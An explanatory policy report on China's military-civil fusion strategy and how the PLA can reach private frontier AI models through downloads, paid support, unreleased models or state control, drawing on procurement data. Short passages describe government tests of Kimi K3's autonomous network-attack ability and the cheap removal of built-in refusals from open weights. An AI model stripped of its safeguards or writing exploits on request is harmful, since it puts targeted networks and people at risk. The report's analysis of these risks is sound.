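# Military-civil fusion and the Chinese military's access to private frontier AI

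## Background: the companies, the military and what access means

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of joining civilian and defence industry, research and infrastructure so that each serves the other. Artificial intelligence is a hard case for the policy because private companies, not state laboratories or arms makers, train China's most capable models. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, wants those models. It can buy from suppliers, download what the companies publish, deal with the developers directly, draw on researchers who move between the civilian and defence sectors, or fall back on laws that oblige a company to help. Beijing has little reason to take the companies over if these routes give the PLA enough access, but nationalization becomes a realistic option if they do not.

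### The seven frontier developers

*Red Lines* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, lists seven leading Chinese developers of general-purpose AI models, which can write code, answer questions and operate software for a user. The list is not exhaustive, since ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the phone maker Xiaomi also train large models.

| Developer | Models | Who owns it | Weights |
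|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen | Public shareholders; shares trade in New York and Hong Kong | Mostly open; some of the largest Qwen models run only on its cloud |
| Tencent | Hunyuan | Public shareholders, Hong Kong; the largest is the Dutch-listed investor Prosus | Open |
| Baidu | Ernie | Public shareholders, Nasdaq and Hong Kong; founder Robin Li has voting control | Closed until 2025, partly open since |
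| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V and R series | Private; grew out of founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer | Open |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | Private; its founders and outside investors, Alibaba among them | Open |
| MiniMax | MiniMax | Public shareholders, Hong Kong, since January 2026 | Open |
| Zhipu (Z.ai abroad) | GLM | Public shareholders, Hong Kong, since January 2026; founders from Tsinghua University, with state-backed funds among the investors | Open |

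None of the seven is a state-owned enterprise, though several depend partly on state money. The House Homeland Security Committee, which investigated Chinese models jointly with the House's China committee from April 2026, found that the leading developers keep operating at heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. The committee was arguing for an American alternative to these models and had reason to stress the state's role, but the losses are not in doubt. According to China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026), both companies were losing more than ten dollars for each dollar of revenue when they went public. Zhipu took 85% of its revenue from installing models on customers' own premises, an arrangement an army would also want.

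China's leading AI companies are small by American standards. The six leading companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic make, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. DeepSeek's headcount at the end of 2025 was one twentieth of Anthropic's (Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). These companies need outside capital, and some can attract a great deal of it. In August 2026 DeepSeek was seeking $7.4 billion at a valuation of $74 billion (Nolan 2026, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*).

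### How far they trail the American frontier

Most careful estimates put the best Chinese models six to nine months behind the best American ones. The research institute Epoch AI, which combines many test results into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gets similar figures from its own tests. CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. CAISI (2026) also found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, was close in general ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old, and had cyber skills matching those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old.

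Later figures do not show Chinese models catching up. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported at the end of November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, another composite of test scores, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. He also cited an Epoch estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The true gap may be larger, since all these measures date a model by its public release. American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months, and there is some evidence that Chinese companies rush theirs out. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead for this reason.

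Other headlines report near parity. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put the gap at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). In October Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, after DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on a test called LiveBench against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. These figures measure the distance between two scores on one scale, which shrinks when a test stops separating strong models, even if the weaker model is still half a year behind. Only three of the top fifteen models in the same LiveBench ranking were Chinese, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

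For a military user, what a model can already do may matter more than the lag, and CNAS argues for judging Chinese systems on that basis. Tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 show why both are worth measuring. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the leading American models did so in 20 cases on average. Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten, and the testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone had given it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result applies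 only to easy targets.

### The military that wants the models

The PLA answers to the Communist Party. Its high command is the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Four services (the Ground Force, Navy, Air Force and Rocket Force) recruit, train and equip the troops, and five regional theatre commands would direct them in a war. In April 2024 Xi dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which had combined space, cyber and electronic warfare since the end of 2015, and replaced it with three smaller forces directly under the Commission. One of them, the Aerospace Force, runs military space operations. The other two matter more for AI. The Cyberspace Force spies on and attacks foreign networks, so a model that finds software flaws would be directly useful to it. The Information Support Force runs the networks and data systems that the rest of the PLA relies on, and a model shared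 by several services would probably run on them.

About ten state-owned defence conglomerates supply the PLA. China Electronics Technology Group makes radars and command systems, Norinco makes land weapons, and Aviation Industry Corporation of China makes aircraft. SASAC, the commission that supervises centrally owned state companies, holds them on the state's behalf, and the industry ministry, MIIT, oversees the whole defence sector. When a frontier model is used in a weapon or a command post, one of these conglomerates will often have built the system around it.

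The military also has its own researchers. The Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing works on doctrine and technology, and the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha trains technical officers and built the Tianhe supercomputers. People with those skills can adapt a model that someone else has trained, but neither institution has published a model that competes with those of the seven companies.

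Chinese military planners want this technology for what they call "intelligentized" warfare (*zhinenghua*). PLA doctrine describes modernization in layers, first engines and armour, then sensors and networks, and now AI that takes over part of the sorting, deciding and steering. In such a war, software would turn sensor data into targets faster than a staff could, propose courses of action to a commander, guide drones that have lost contact with their operators, and disrupt the enemy's information. The PLA's purchases already lean in this direction. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined PLA contracts from 2020, before ChatGPT, and found the most interest in intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition for autonomous vehicles. It also found that some officers had serious reservations about lethal autonomous weapons.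 Much of intelligentized warfare needs image recognition and control software more than it needs a language model, so the seven developers matter most for the parts that involve reading, planning, writing code and breaking into networks.

### Open and closed weights

A trained model is a large file of numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Zhipu's GLM-5, from February 2026, has 744 billion of them. A developer that keeps its weights closed runs the model on its own servers and sells the answers. It can log what customers ask, refuse some requests and cut a customer off. A developer that publishes the weights gives all of that up. Anyone can run the file on machines with no internet connection, as a classified network requires, and can train it further on private data. Users can also remove the model's built-in refusals. The House committee put the computing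 cost of doing this to a recent Zhipu model at a few thousand dollars. The developer cannot recall the file and may never learn who has it.

Even when a company publishes a model, it keeps the training data, the full training recipe and its engineers' experience, and a downloaded file does not improve until the developer releases a new one.

Chinese companies publish model weights much more than their American rivals do. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese and open-weight, and that four of them came from Tencent, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), planned to publish its weights on the 27th. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as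 good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. A PLA unit that relied only on free downloads would therefore have run a week or two behind these companies' paying customers. However, the House committee noted that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If the companies stopped publishing weights to keep foreigners out, the PLA would lose its free downloads too and would have to ask the developers for access.

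### Four levels of access

"The military has access to Chinese AI" can refer to four very different levels of access. The examples use one imagined customer, a Cyberspace Force unit that looks for flaws in foreign network software.

1. Published weights. The unit downloads GLM or Kimi, installs it on a closed network and trains it further on its own collection of past exploits. The developer plays no part and may never find out.
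2. Paid support from the developer. The model runs slowly on the unit's Huawei chips, so the unit pays the company to send engineers who install it, tune it and repair it when it breaks. The company now knows its customer and earns money from it, but the underlying model is still one that anybody could have downloaded.
3. Unreleased models, staff or computing. The company hands over a version that it has not published, for instance one that it trained to write exploits without refusing. Or it lends the unit researchers, or time on its own chips. The unit has something that no ordinary customer can get.
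4. Power to direct the research and exclude others. The military decides that the company's next large training run will go into attacking networks, and it forbids the company to publish the result or to sell it to anyone else.

Evidence for one level of access is not evidence for the next. A military unit's tender, a notice of what it wants to buy, may ask for DeepSeek by name, but any software firm can answer it by installing the free model file, and DeepSeek need not have heard of the unit. An award to Zhipu for installation work would prove that the buyer paid for support, but not whether it got anything unpublished. Even a loan of company engineers to the military would not show that officers choose what the company trains next.

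Higher levels of access also leave fewer public traces. A unit that downloads a model may still publish a tender for the servers, but one that receives a secret version has every reason to publish nothing. The lack of public traces at the upper two levels is therefore only weak evidence that no unit has such access, and it is not evidence that any unit does.

### Formal nationalization

Formal nationalization means that the state takes ownership or direct management of a company. Much of what Beijing does to private firms falls short of that. A state fund may hold a minority stake, a Party committee may sit inside the company, a regulator may tell managers what it expects, and a law may oblige them to help the security services. These give the state influence or the power to compel, but the founders and shareholders still own the business and run it day to day. Ownership would let the state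 appoint the managers, set the research budget and turn customers away, but the state would also bear the losses.

The first of the four levels of access needs nothing from the developer, the second needs only a willing seller, and the third needs the developer's consent or an order it cannot refuse. State ownership of the company is most clearly useful at the fourth, where the state wants to steer the research itself and shut others out. It is not clear that Beijing wants that. In written testimony to the House's China committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through industry and public services rather than to reach artificial general intelligence, although he added that the military and security agencies have long sought AI for attack and defence. A government with those priorities benefits when models circulate widely, and would lose some of that benefit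 by reserving one for the PLA.

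## Military-civil fusion as a policy

Chinese leaders have tried since 1978 to make the civilian economy and the defence industry serve each other. Deng Xiaoping's version, civil-military integration (*junmin jiehe*), encouraged state arms makers to also produce civilian goods. According to McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, Deng wanted to help the civilian economy and make the defence sector more efficient. The PLA wants AI to move the other way, from civilian firms to the military. Chinese officials call this direction *mincanjun*, usually translated as "spin-on".

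Spin-on made little headway under Deng's successors. In the 1990s and 2000s few civilian companies had the capital or skills to enter the defence market, and the PLA kept buying weapons from its usual state suppliers. According to Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai's CNAS policy brief *Myths and Realities of China’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), corruption and familiarity seem to have led some senior officers to stay with those suppliers even when a private firm had something better. Hu Jintao introduced the term military-civil fusion (*junmin ronghe*) in 2007.

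### Xi's commission

Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015. In January 2017 he set up a central commission to guide the strategy and, as War on the Rocks noted, took charge of the commission himself. The commission belongs to the Communist Party, and its members run the most powerful Party, state and military bodies. Its rank matters because no ordinary ministry can give orders to the PLA. Chinese officials also answer to two sets of superiors, one in their ministry and one in the local government, each with its own interests. Only the Party leadership has authority over the ministries, the local governments and the PLA.

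Xi reorganized military purchasing at the same time. In 2016 he broke up the General Armaments Department, which had long controlled weapons research and buying and had a reputation for corruption. Its work went to several new bodies, chiefly the Equipment Development Department, which answers to the Central Military Commission. In October 2017 the Party added military-civil fusion to its constitution as one of seven strategies for its members to carry out.

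Kania and Laskai think Xi raised military-civil fusion to the top because decades of lower-level effort had stalled.

### Why officials stopped using the phrase

The phrase "military-civil fusion" has largely disappeared from Chinese public documents. Cheung (2023) writes in *National Strategic Integration* that the authorities censored it in 2019, as foreign criticism grew. They had promoted the policy openly in the mid-2010s through published documents, trade fairs and academic research, but found that the publicity helped foreign governments argue for restrictions on Chinese technology. McFaul and colleagues call the reasons for the decline unclear. The timing fits Cheung's account, but Beijing has never explained the change.

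Officials now speak of the "integrated national strategic system and capabilities". Xi began using this phrase while he still spoke of "military-civil fusion". IDSA's *China Pursues ‘National Strategic Integration’ for its Centenary Goals* dates his first use of its core to an August 2016 speech at the headquarters of the Strategic Support Force, while Cheung dates it to a 2017 meeting of the fusion commission. Xi used both terms in his report to the Party congress in October 2017. In five major state, Party and military outlets, Cheung found fewer than 20 mentions of the newer term a year on average between 2017 and 2021, but 127 in the first nine months of 2023, after Xi had spoken about it to military delegates at the annual session of the National People's Congress, China's legislature.

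The institutions mostly stayed the same when the wording changed. He Kun, a scholar at the PLA's National Defence University, wrote in 2023 that the commission Xi founded for fusion was responsible for designing and supervising the new system. *Xi Struggles to Keep Military Construction Reform on Course at Two Sessions* (Tang, 2025) treats the two phrases as names for one strategy. Cheung sees a broader effort that also covers industrial supply chains, strategic reserves and preparation for a major war. The war in Ukraine increased concern about this preparation by showing Chinese officers how much a modern war draws on a country's finance, technology and communications. In March 2023 the Party added a Central Science and Technology Commission, which Cheung expects to share leadership of the effort.

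The larger change may be that outsiders can see less of the policy. Cheung expected Beijing to publish few if any policy documents on the new system, and many of the figures still cited on private participation date from 2016 to 2019.

Beijing describes the policy as ordinary good management. Xi told military delegates in 2023 that its purpose was to coordinate development with security, and economic construction with national defence. Chinese scholars also use the term "military-civil fusion" for the way the United States links its companies and its armed forces, and according to CNAS they regard America as the most fused country. The comparison is fair as far as methods go, since the PLA has copied several American ones. But an American company can publicly refuse a military customer or take the government to court, and a Chinese company has much less protection.

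### The 2026–2030 plan

The current five-year plan, released in March 2026, has a chapter on the policy. In the English translation, Euclera's *15th Five-Year Plan*, the chapter never uses the phrase "military-civil fusion", but most of its contents would have counted as military-civil fusion: joint planning, shared resources, common military and civilian standards, and infrastructure that meets defence requirements. It also includes a promise to "improve the channel for military adoption of frontier science and technology achievements" from the civilian side. That covers AI models, though the chapter names no companies and does not require companies to take part.

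Tang's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* compares the text with the two previous plans and finds a few real additions. One is that the military should formally submit its requirements so that civilian planners know what it needs. Another is the promise about civilian technology, which in the Chinese text refers to "green channels", or fast-track procedures. Tang takes this as a hint that the normal route is still blocked. The PLA's own newspaper warned in 2019 that civilian participation was slow or even stalling in some regions.

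### How a private firm comes into the system

The Equipment Development Department oversees weapons buying for the whole PLA, while the services run their own purchasing programmes. The Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission steers longer-term research. The PLA tells civilian firms what it needs by publishing equipment catalogues and, since 2015, by putting some of its tenders online. The Science and Technology Commission also set up a "rapid-response" group in Shenzhen, where many technology companies have their headquarters, to find commercial products with military uses. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit does a similar job in Silicon Valley.

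After a contract is signed, military representatives supervise the supplier's work. The PLA has never had enough of them, and by 2022 about 80% were civilians on military contracts. *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People’s Liberation Army’s Procurement Bottlenecks?* (Liao and Arostegui, 2026) reports that many came straight from the private sector and knew little about military procedure. Representatives posted to private firms have the hardest time, because those firms know less about military rules and have less influence than state conglomerates.

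**Guidance funds** combine state and commercial money and invest it in firms the state wants to encourage. CNAS counted more than 35 funds dedicated to military-civil fusion between 2015 and early 2021, with a combined target of over $68.5 billion, to be paid out over several years. There is some evidence that guidance funds have overstated what they raised and left some of the money they did raise unspent. It is also unclear how much has gone back to the state-owned arms industry.

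By 2022 the government had set up more than 30 industrial demonstration bases, where civilian firms that enter the defence supply chain get tax breaks, subsidies and infrastructure. Local governments run much of the programme, so the terms vary from place to place.

In a joint laboratory, a company and a defence body pool staff and data on a shared problem. SubBlue, a maker of underwater robots, became a partner of an AI fusion centre in Tianjin that works with the Academy of Military Sciences. Baidu, a frontier AI developer, set up a joint laboratory with China Electronics Technology Group, reportedly to study AI for command and control. Joint laboratories can give the military access to a company's staff, which buying finished software does not, but it is hard to tell from the name alone how much work is done there.

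MIIT gives the title "little giant" to small firms that are strong in one narrow technology, which brings them subsidies and easier credit. The program is industrial policy for the whole economy. A sensor company may use the money to reach the quality a military buyer expects, but the title does not authorize it to do classified work.

### Licences and clearances

A private firm may need up to four approvals before it can work on a weapon. It needs a Weapons and Equipment Research and Production Certificate to develop or make advanced weapons systems. It may also need a secrecy clearance, which depends on how highly the state classifies the work and requires the firm to secure its premises, staff and computers. The PLA has also required a military quality certificate and a place on its register of approved equipment contractors, but it later merged these two steps. The firm pays most of the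 cost of these approvals before it wins a contract.

Not every sale to the PLA requires the full set of certificates. A company that sells it office software is not making weapons, and CNAS notes that only some of the firms involved in fusion need the production certificate. About 1,000 private enterprises held one in 2016.

Ownership is the harder problem for the AI companies. As of 2021, firms with foreign investors, including investors from Hong Kong and Macau, could not obtain the necessary licences. Chinese analysts considered purely domestic funding an important condition for sensitive national security contracts. The cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 left the New York Stock Exchange and listed its shares in China, apparently to show its loyalty. Five of the seven frontier developers (Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, MiniMax and Zhipu) are listed in New York or Hong Kong, so a strict reading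 of the rule would exclude them from licensed weapons work. DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, looks closest to qualifying.

The rule may matter less than it appears to. Officials can make exceptions for a company they value, although CNAS found them reluctant to work with firms that have overseas ties. An integrator that already holds the clearances can also install an open-weight model itself, in which case the developer needs no licence. The licensing system therefore encourages the PLA to use downloaded models instead of contracting directly with their developers.

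### Is there a mandate?

American officials have often described fusion as a legal duty on every Chinese company. Mike Pence, then vice-president, said that companies in China had to share their technology with the military "by law and presidential fiat". The investor Peter Thiel pointed to a change in China's constitution. Kania and Laskai reply that no such law exists. Thiel seems to have meant the Party's constitution, which binds Party members, not companies. China's legislature put a fusion law on its agenda as early as 2012 and had a draft by 2018, but Liao and Arostegui found that it was still unpublished in January 2026. Many Chinese experts see the lack of a law as an obstacle, because nobody has settled who owns technology that a company and the military develop together.

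Kania and Laskai accept that the party-state can force a company to hand over a technology even though China has no fusion law, but they argue that force works badly as a routine method. Modern weapons have tens of thousands of parts from thousands of suppliers, and no government can coerce all of them into working together well. This argument is weaker for AI models than for aircraft, since a model's weights are one file that a single company holds. Coercion would work less well after the weights are handed over, because the company's engineers would still have to adapt the model and train the next one.

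Others think that fusion is real but don't base that view on a legal mandate. FDD's *Commerce Department Targets Chinese Firms Engaged in Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) describes an effort to draw civilian technology firms into the military-industrial base. Jamestown Foundation's *A Five-Year Plan for Managed Confrontation* goes further, presenting the 2026–2030 plan as the culmination of a ten-year project under Xi to fuse economic planning, security strategy and control of technology. That is a fair description of what the leadership wants, but it does not show whether a given company works for the PLA.

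### How far it has got

Chinese experts estimated that only 2% of the country's private high-tech firms did defence work in 2019, mostly in supporting roles, up from less than 1% in 2010. Liao and Arostegui put the number of civilian firms approved as defence suppliers at about 2,000 in 2019 and say the number has grown since. The 2% figure may understate the military's access to useful firms, because most technology companies make nothing an army needs and the 2% could include many of those that do. It may also overstate private participation, because some of the "private" firms are subsidiaries of state conglomerates. China Far East International Tendering, for example, marketed itself as a civilian contractor but belonged to China Electronics Technology Group. In 2024 it was implicated in a major leak of classified information while buying for a PLA unit.

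More recent contract data, covered in the next section, shows many firms without declared state ownership selling AI-related products to the PLA. McFaul and colleagues, who collected the data, could not tell whether fusion policy caused these sales, which may have happened simply because the firms had products the PLA wanted.

The state-owned conglomerates are the obstacle that critics mention most. They still dominate the defence industry, helped by privileged access to state finance. Their chief executives hold the rank of vice-minister, which gives them influence over the officials who are supposed to check their work. Liao and Arostegui say that this often leads to contracts with vague specifications and flexible deadlines. Even a private company with a better product has to compete against these official ties.

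Corruption has reached the offices in charge of the reforms. The purges of 2023–2024 removed Li Shangfu, the defence minister and a former head of the Equipment Development Department, along with the commander of the Rocket Force and executives of state arms companies. Rao Wenmin, who represented the same department when Xi promoted the new phrase in March 2023, lost his seat in the legislature by the end of that year. In October 2025 Beijing purged nine more senior military leaders, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission.

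Xi does not seem satisfied. Tang compared Xi's speeches to military delegates in 2019 and 2025 and found the same complaints about bottlenecks, funding, auditing and corruption, expressed more urgently in 2025. The speakers Xi heard were senior officials in 2019 but mostly came from front-line units in 2025. Tang speculates that Xi no longer trusts what his top officers tell him.

Analysts disagree about what effect the purges will have. In his article on the 2026–2030 plan, Tang argues that the purges show officers the consequences of ignoring orders, and that new regulations make token compliance harder. He adds that the PLA made great progress over the past decade despite its inefficiencies, so fixing even some of them could produce more than outsiders expect. Liao and Arostegui think that loyalty campaigns discourage the risk-taking that innovation needs. An officer who fears an investigation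 has good reason to buy from a familiar state supplier, since nobody will question that choice.

Few analysts dismiss the policy altogether. *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy* (Lee, 2025) concludes that it has sped up modernization, but that bureaucracy slows the coordination of research. Liao and Arostegui partly credit the involvement of universities and private firms for hypersonic weapons, drone swarms and AI-enabled command systems. These came from long state programmes, which suit PLA procurement, where development normally takes three years for a key project and two for a general one.

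Language models change too quickly for that schedule. Zhipu alone released three versions of GLM between February and August 2026, so a model chosen at the start of a two-year project would be several versions old by the end. The "green channels" in the new plan would help if they let a unit replace the model without starting a new procurement, but the plan's chapter on fusion does not specify whether they do.

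## How the military buys AI from private firms

The PLA buys much of its AI through smaller purchases than it makes for weapons, and much faster. A unit that wants a translation tool or a program that sorts drone footage can publish a request, choose a supplier and expect a working system within months. CSET has collected thousands of these requests from 2023 and 2024, so purchasing is the best-documented way that private companies' AI reaches the Chinese military.

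### From a requirement to a contract

A purchase begins when a unit's staff write down what the system must do and on what terms. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) posted two such lists in July 2025. *软件开发服务项目需求参数公示* (NUDT, 2025) covers upgrades to the university's graduate admissions and training system, its cloud platform and the software that passes data between separate networks. *软件开发服务采购项目需求参数公示* (NUDT, 2025) covers a teaching platform and an "intelligent" system for collecting and analysing data. Under both, the software must run on Chinese hardware and software, in an environment the university provides. The university owns the source code, the documents and the intellectual property, and it can change some requirements during the project. It shows its programming standards only to the winning bidder, after that bidder signs a confidentiality agreement.

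These are ordinary office jobs, but a frontier developer would find the ownership clause hard to accept. A software company can hand over the code for a course-registration page, but Moonshot would be very unlikely to give up the rights to Kimi for the price of one installation. An integrator could accept the clause more easily by writing the surrounding software itself and adding a model that anyone may download, though the contract would still need an exception for the model.

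The unit then advertises. In January 2015, the General Armament Department, which Xi broke up a year later, opened a website for weapons procurement. The site was to publish procurement information every January and July, along with policies and lists of enterprises, according to IBTimes UK's *China launches military procurement website to make defence operations more transparent*. Private firms could register, and the department said it wanted to break down barriers to procurement, according to SHINE's *China launches website on military weaponry procurement*. Five bidders, some military and some civilian, won the site's first competitive tender, which closed that April. The department said it had paid well below the budgets of earlier years for goods valued at about 90 million yuan ($14.5 million), according to People's Daily Online's *PLA weaponry procurement costs 'significantly' less*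 (2015).

Almost all the tenders collected in *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) were of four types: early disclosures that a unit intends to buy, general procurement announcements, requests for quotations, and open tenders. The type affects how much a supplier can bargain. The PLA has its own procurement rules but shares some vocabulary with the civilian government, whose definitions are in the Ministry of Finance's *政府采购非招标采购方式管理办法* (2013). In a request for quotations, each supplier gives one price and cannot change it. In a competitive negotiation, a panel talks to qualified suppliers before they make final offers. In a single-source purchase, the buyer deals with one supplier it has already chosen.

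After the bidding, the unit publishes an award notice with the winner's name, a description of the product and, in about three cases out of four, the price. Most notices also list the bidders, up to the three with the strongest bids. The PLA also discloses some of its single-source purchases. Military representatives then supervise the work under rules for equipment contracts that took effect on 20 March 2022 (Grevatt 2022).

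McFaul and colleagues write that a firm that does well on a public contract can go on to win non-public contracts, by invitation or as the only candidate, and that military contracts can pay better margins than civilian sales. This would explain why so many firms bid for small jobs. The evidence is thin, because CSET's source is a pseudonymous 2024 article on the Chinese portal Sohu about how private firms become military suppliers. The account is plausible, but nobody outside the system can count the non-public contracts or say how many went to private firms.

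### Who wins the public contracts

McFaul and colleagues gathered 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used both Chinese keyword searches and an OpenAI model to judge the notices, and a human reviewed the cases where the two methods disagreed. They counted any purchase that might help develop or deploy AI or autonomous systems, apart from medical ones. The dataset therefore includes language models, drones, flight simulators, virtual-reality equipment and data labelling, and only some of it concerns the kind of model that the seven frontier developers make.

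The 2,090 notices that include a price total only $535.5 million over two years. By comparison, the PLA planned to spend $1.85 billion on bulletproof plates in a single open tender in 2020, according to China Military Online's *PLA conducts largest ever procurement of individual protective equipment* (2020).

At least 3,789 organisations bid for the AI-related contracts, and 1,560 won one or more. The top 25 won 23% of the contracts. McFaul and colleagues credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent if the subsidiary declared one. They then examined the 338 organisations with at least two contracts and sorted them into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning firms that do not report state ownership.

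| Type of supplier | Suppliers with two or more contracts | Contracts | Total published value | Average value | Contracts without a published value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 | 21% |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 | 22% |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 | 36% |

The contract count for state-owned enterprises is an estimate from their total and average values.

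Nontraditional vendors won nearly half of these contracts but only about a quarter of the money. The average contract won by a state-owned enterprise was worth more than four times the average won by a nontraditional vendor. Research institutes belonging to state conglomerates won $132.9 million, more than all 243 nontraditional vendors combined. Of the fifteen organisations with the most contracts, eleven were state-owned enterprises or research bodies with defence ties. China Electronics Technology Group won 90 contracts, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research organisation, won 92 through its many institutes. The Seven Sons of National Defence, the universities closest to the arms industry, together won 114.

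Contract value is a poor guide to how much software matters. A radar network is expensive because the price includes building the radars. But if a small firm installs a downloaded language model for $170,000, the PLA benefits from training that cost the developer far more, and the price includes almost none of that cost. The number of contracts is therefore the better measure of how many private firms have learned to sell AI to the military, while contract value shows who still builds the large systems.

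The classification also leaves out most of the winners, 1,222 organisations that won one contract each. Together they received about $148 million, more than the 243 nontraditional vendors did. If most of them are small private firms, the table considerably understates the private share, but nobody has checked who owns them.

The PLA published 1,039 notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of about 20%. (The CSET study gives 16%, which does not match its own counts.) The comparison leaves out January to April because CSET lacks part of the data for early 2023. The value of the notices rose by 12.5%, to $183.2 million. Part of the increase could come from units publishing more of what they buy, so the PLA's purchases may not have grown that much.

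McFaul and colleagues also found that nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts they were recorded as bidding for, while state-owned enterprises won 63%. They think this challenges the view that state firms face little competition. The evidence is weak because each notice shows at most three bidders and the comparison leaves out firms that won fewer than two contracts, so many losing bids are missing. The rates could also be similar because state firms and nontraditional vendors mostly bid for different jobs, as the gap in contract size suggests.

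"Nontraditional" vendors can also have ties to the state. Sichuan Tengden, with six contracts, makes the TB-001 combat drone, which the PLA Rocket Force has flown around Japan and Taiwan. The company is one of the first known suppliers outside the state-owned arms industry to sell the PLA a complete weapons platform. But its founder came from a design institute of Aviation Industry Corporation of China, the state aircraft maker, and two provincial-level governments have invested in it. CSET accepts that many of its nontraditional vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. Most are also young and small. Two-thirds started after 2010, and 208 of the 243 have less than $10 million in registered capital, the amount shareholders have promised to invest.

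### iFlytek Digital

iFlytek Digital, a company in Hefei, won 20 contracts in the two years, more than any other nontraditional vendor. It agreed to supply systems that included one for speech processing and translation and one for decision support. The Chinese titles of both contracts begin with the character *mou*, "a certain", which buyers use to avoid identifying a system. Outsiders can learn that the PLA bought speech software from iFlytek Digital, but not which unit uses it or whose speech it processes.

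The company grew out of iFlytek, China's best-known speech-recognition firm, which also trains a large language model called Spark. iFlytek helped develop China's first mass system for automatically recognizing and monitoring voices, and played a key role in state surveillance programmes in Xinjiang and Tibet. In late 2019, the US Commerce Department put iFlytek on the Entity List, which restricts exports to it.

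iFlytek Digital was a subsidiary until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares. According to a Chinese report that McFaul and colleagues cite, the people who ultimately benefited from the new ownership were iFlytek executives. On paper the military supplier and the speech company became separate businesses, although some of the same people still stood behind both. The reason for the sale is unclear. CSET counts iFlytek Digital as a nontraditional vendor because it does not report being owned by, or affiliated with, a state company or research institution, even though iFlytek itself has links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

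The case shows how a company that trains language models could regularly supply the PLA without being named as the winner. A search for iFlytek's declared subsidiaries after 2021 would miss all 20 contracts, and CSET made the connection only because somebody had looked into who owned the buyer. The contracts do not show whether the PLA received Spark or any other general-purpose model. iFlytek was in the business of speech recognition and translation long before large language models existed.

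### What the PLA asks for

The award notices name the winners but give little detail about the products, while tenders give far more. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related tenders from the same two years, using the same combination of keywords and an OpenAI model, and read a large subset themselves. Their first report covers command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. They did not count the tenders by type, because many combine several techniques and others contain too little detail, so the study shows the range of the PLA's requests better than how common each type is.

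Most of the targeting requests are for software that finds, identifies and tracks objects. The PLA wants to follow ships using combined satellite images, radar and video, to recognize submarines from sonar recordings, and to calculate satellite orbits. One tender was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another, for base security, covered over 1,000 cameras, more than 250 drones and over 130 pairs of translation glasses. None of the tenders was for a major weapons system, and a language model would add little to most of what they requested.

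Other requests fit the frontier developers' models much better. One unit wanted "large foundation models" working together on video, images, speech, text and code from news and government sources. Another wanted a language model to gather information online about the targets of influence operations. Others asked for quick translation of Ukrainian documents, or for a language model to detect early signs of an epidemic online. One tender described a library of faked video, audio and images, drawing on material in at least ten languages. For cyber operations, units wanted tools that detect hidden backdoors and a platform that lures intruders into decoy systems and traces them to their source. The documents often don't specify whether AI would do the work, and the researchers included some of the cyber tenders only because they involved collecting large amounts of data.

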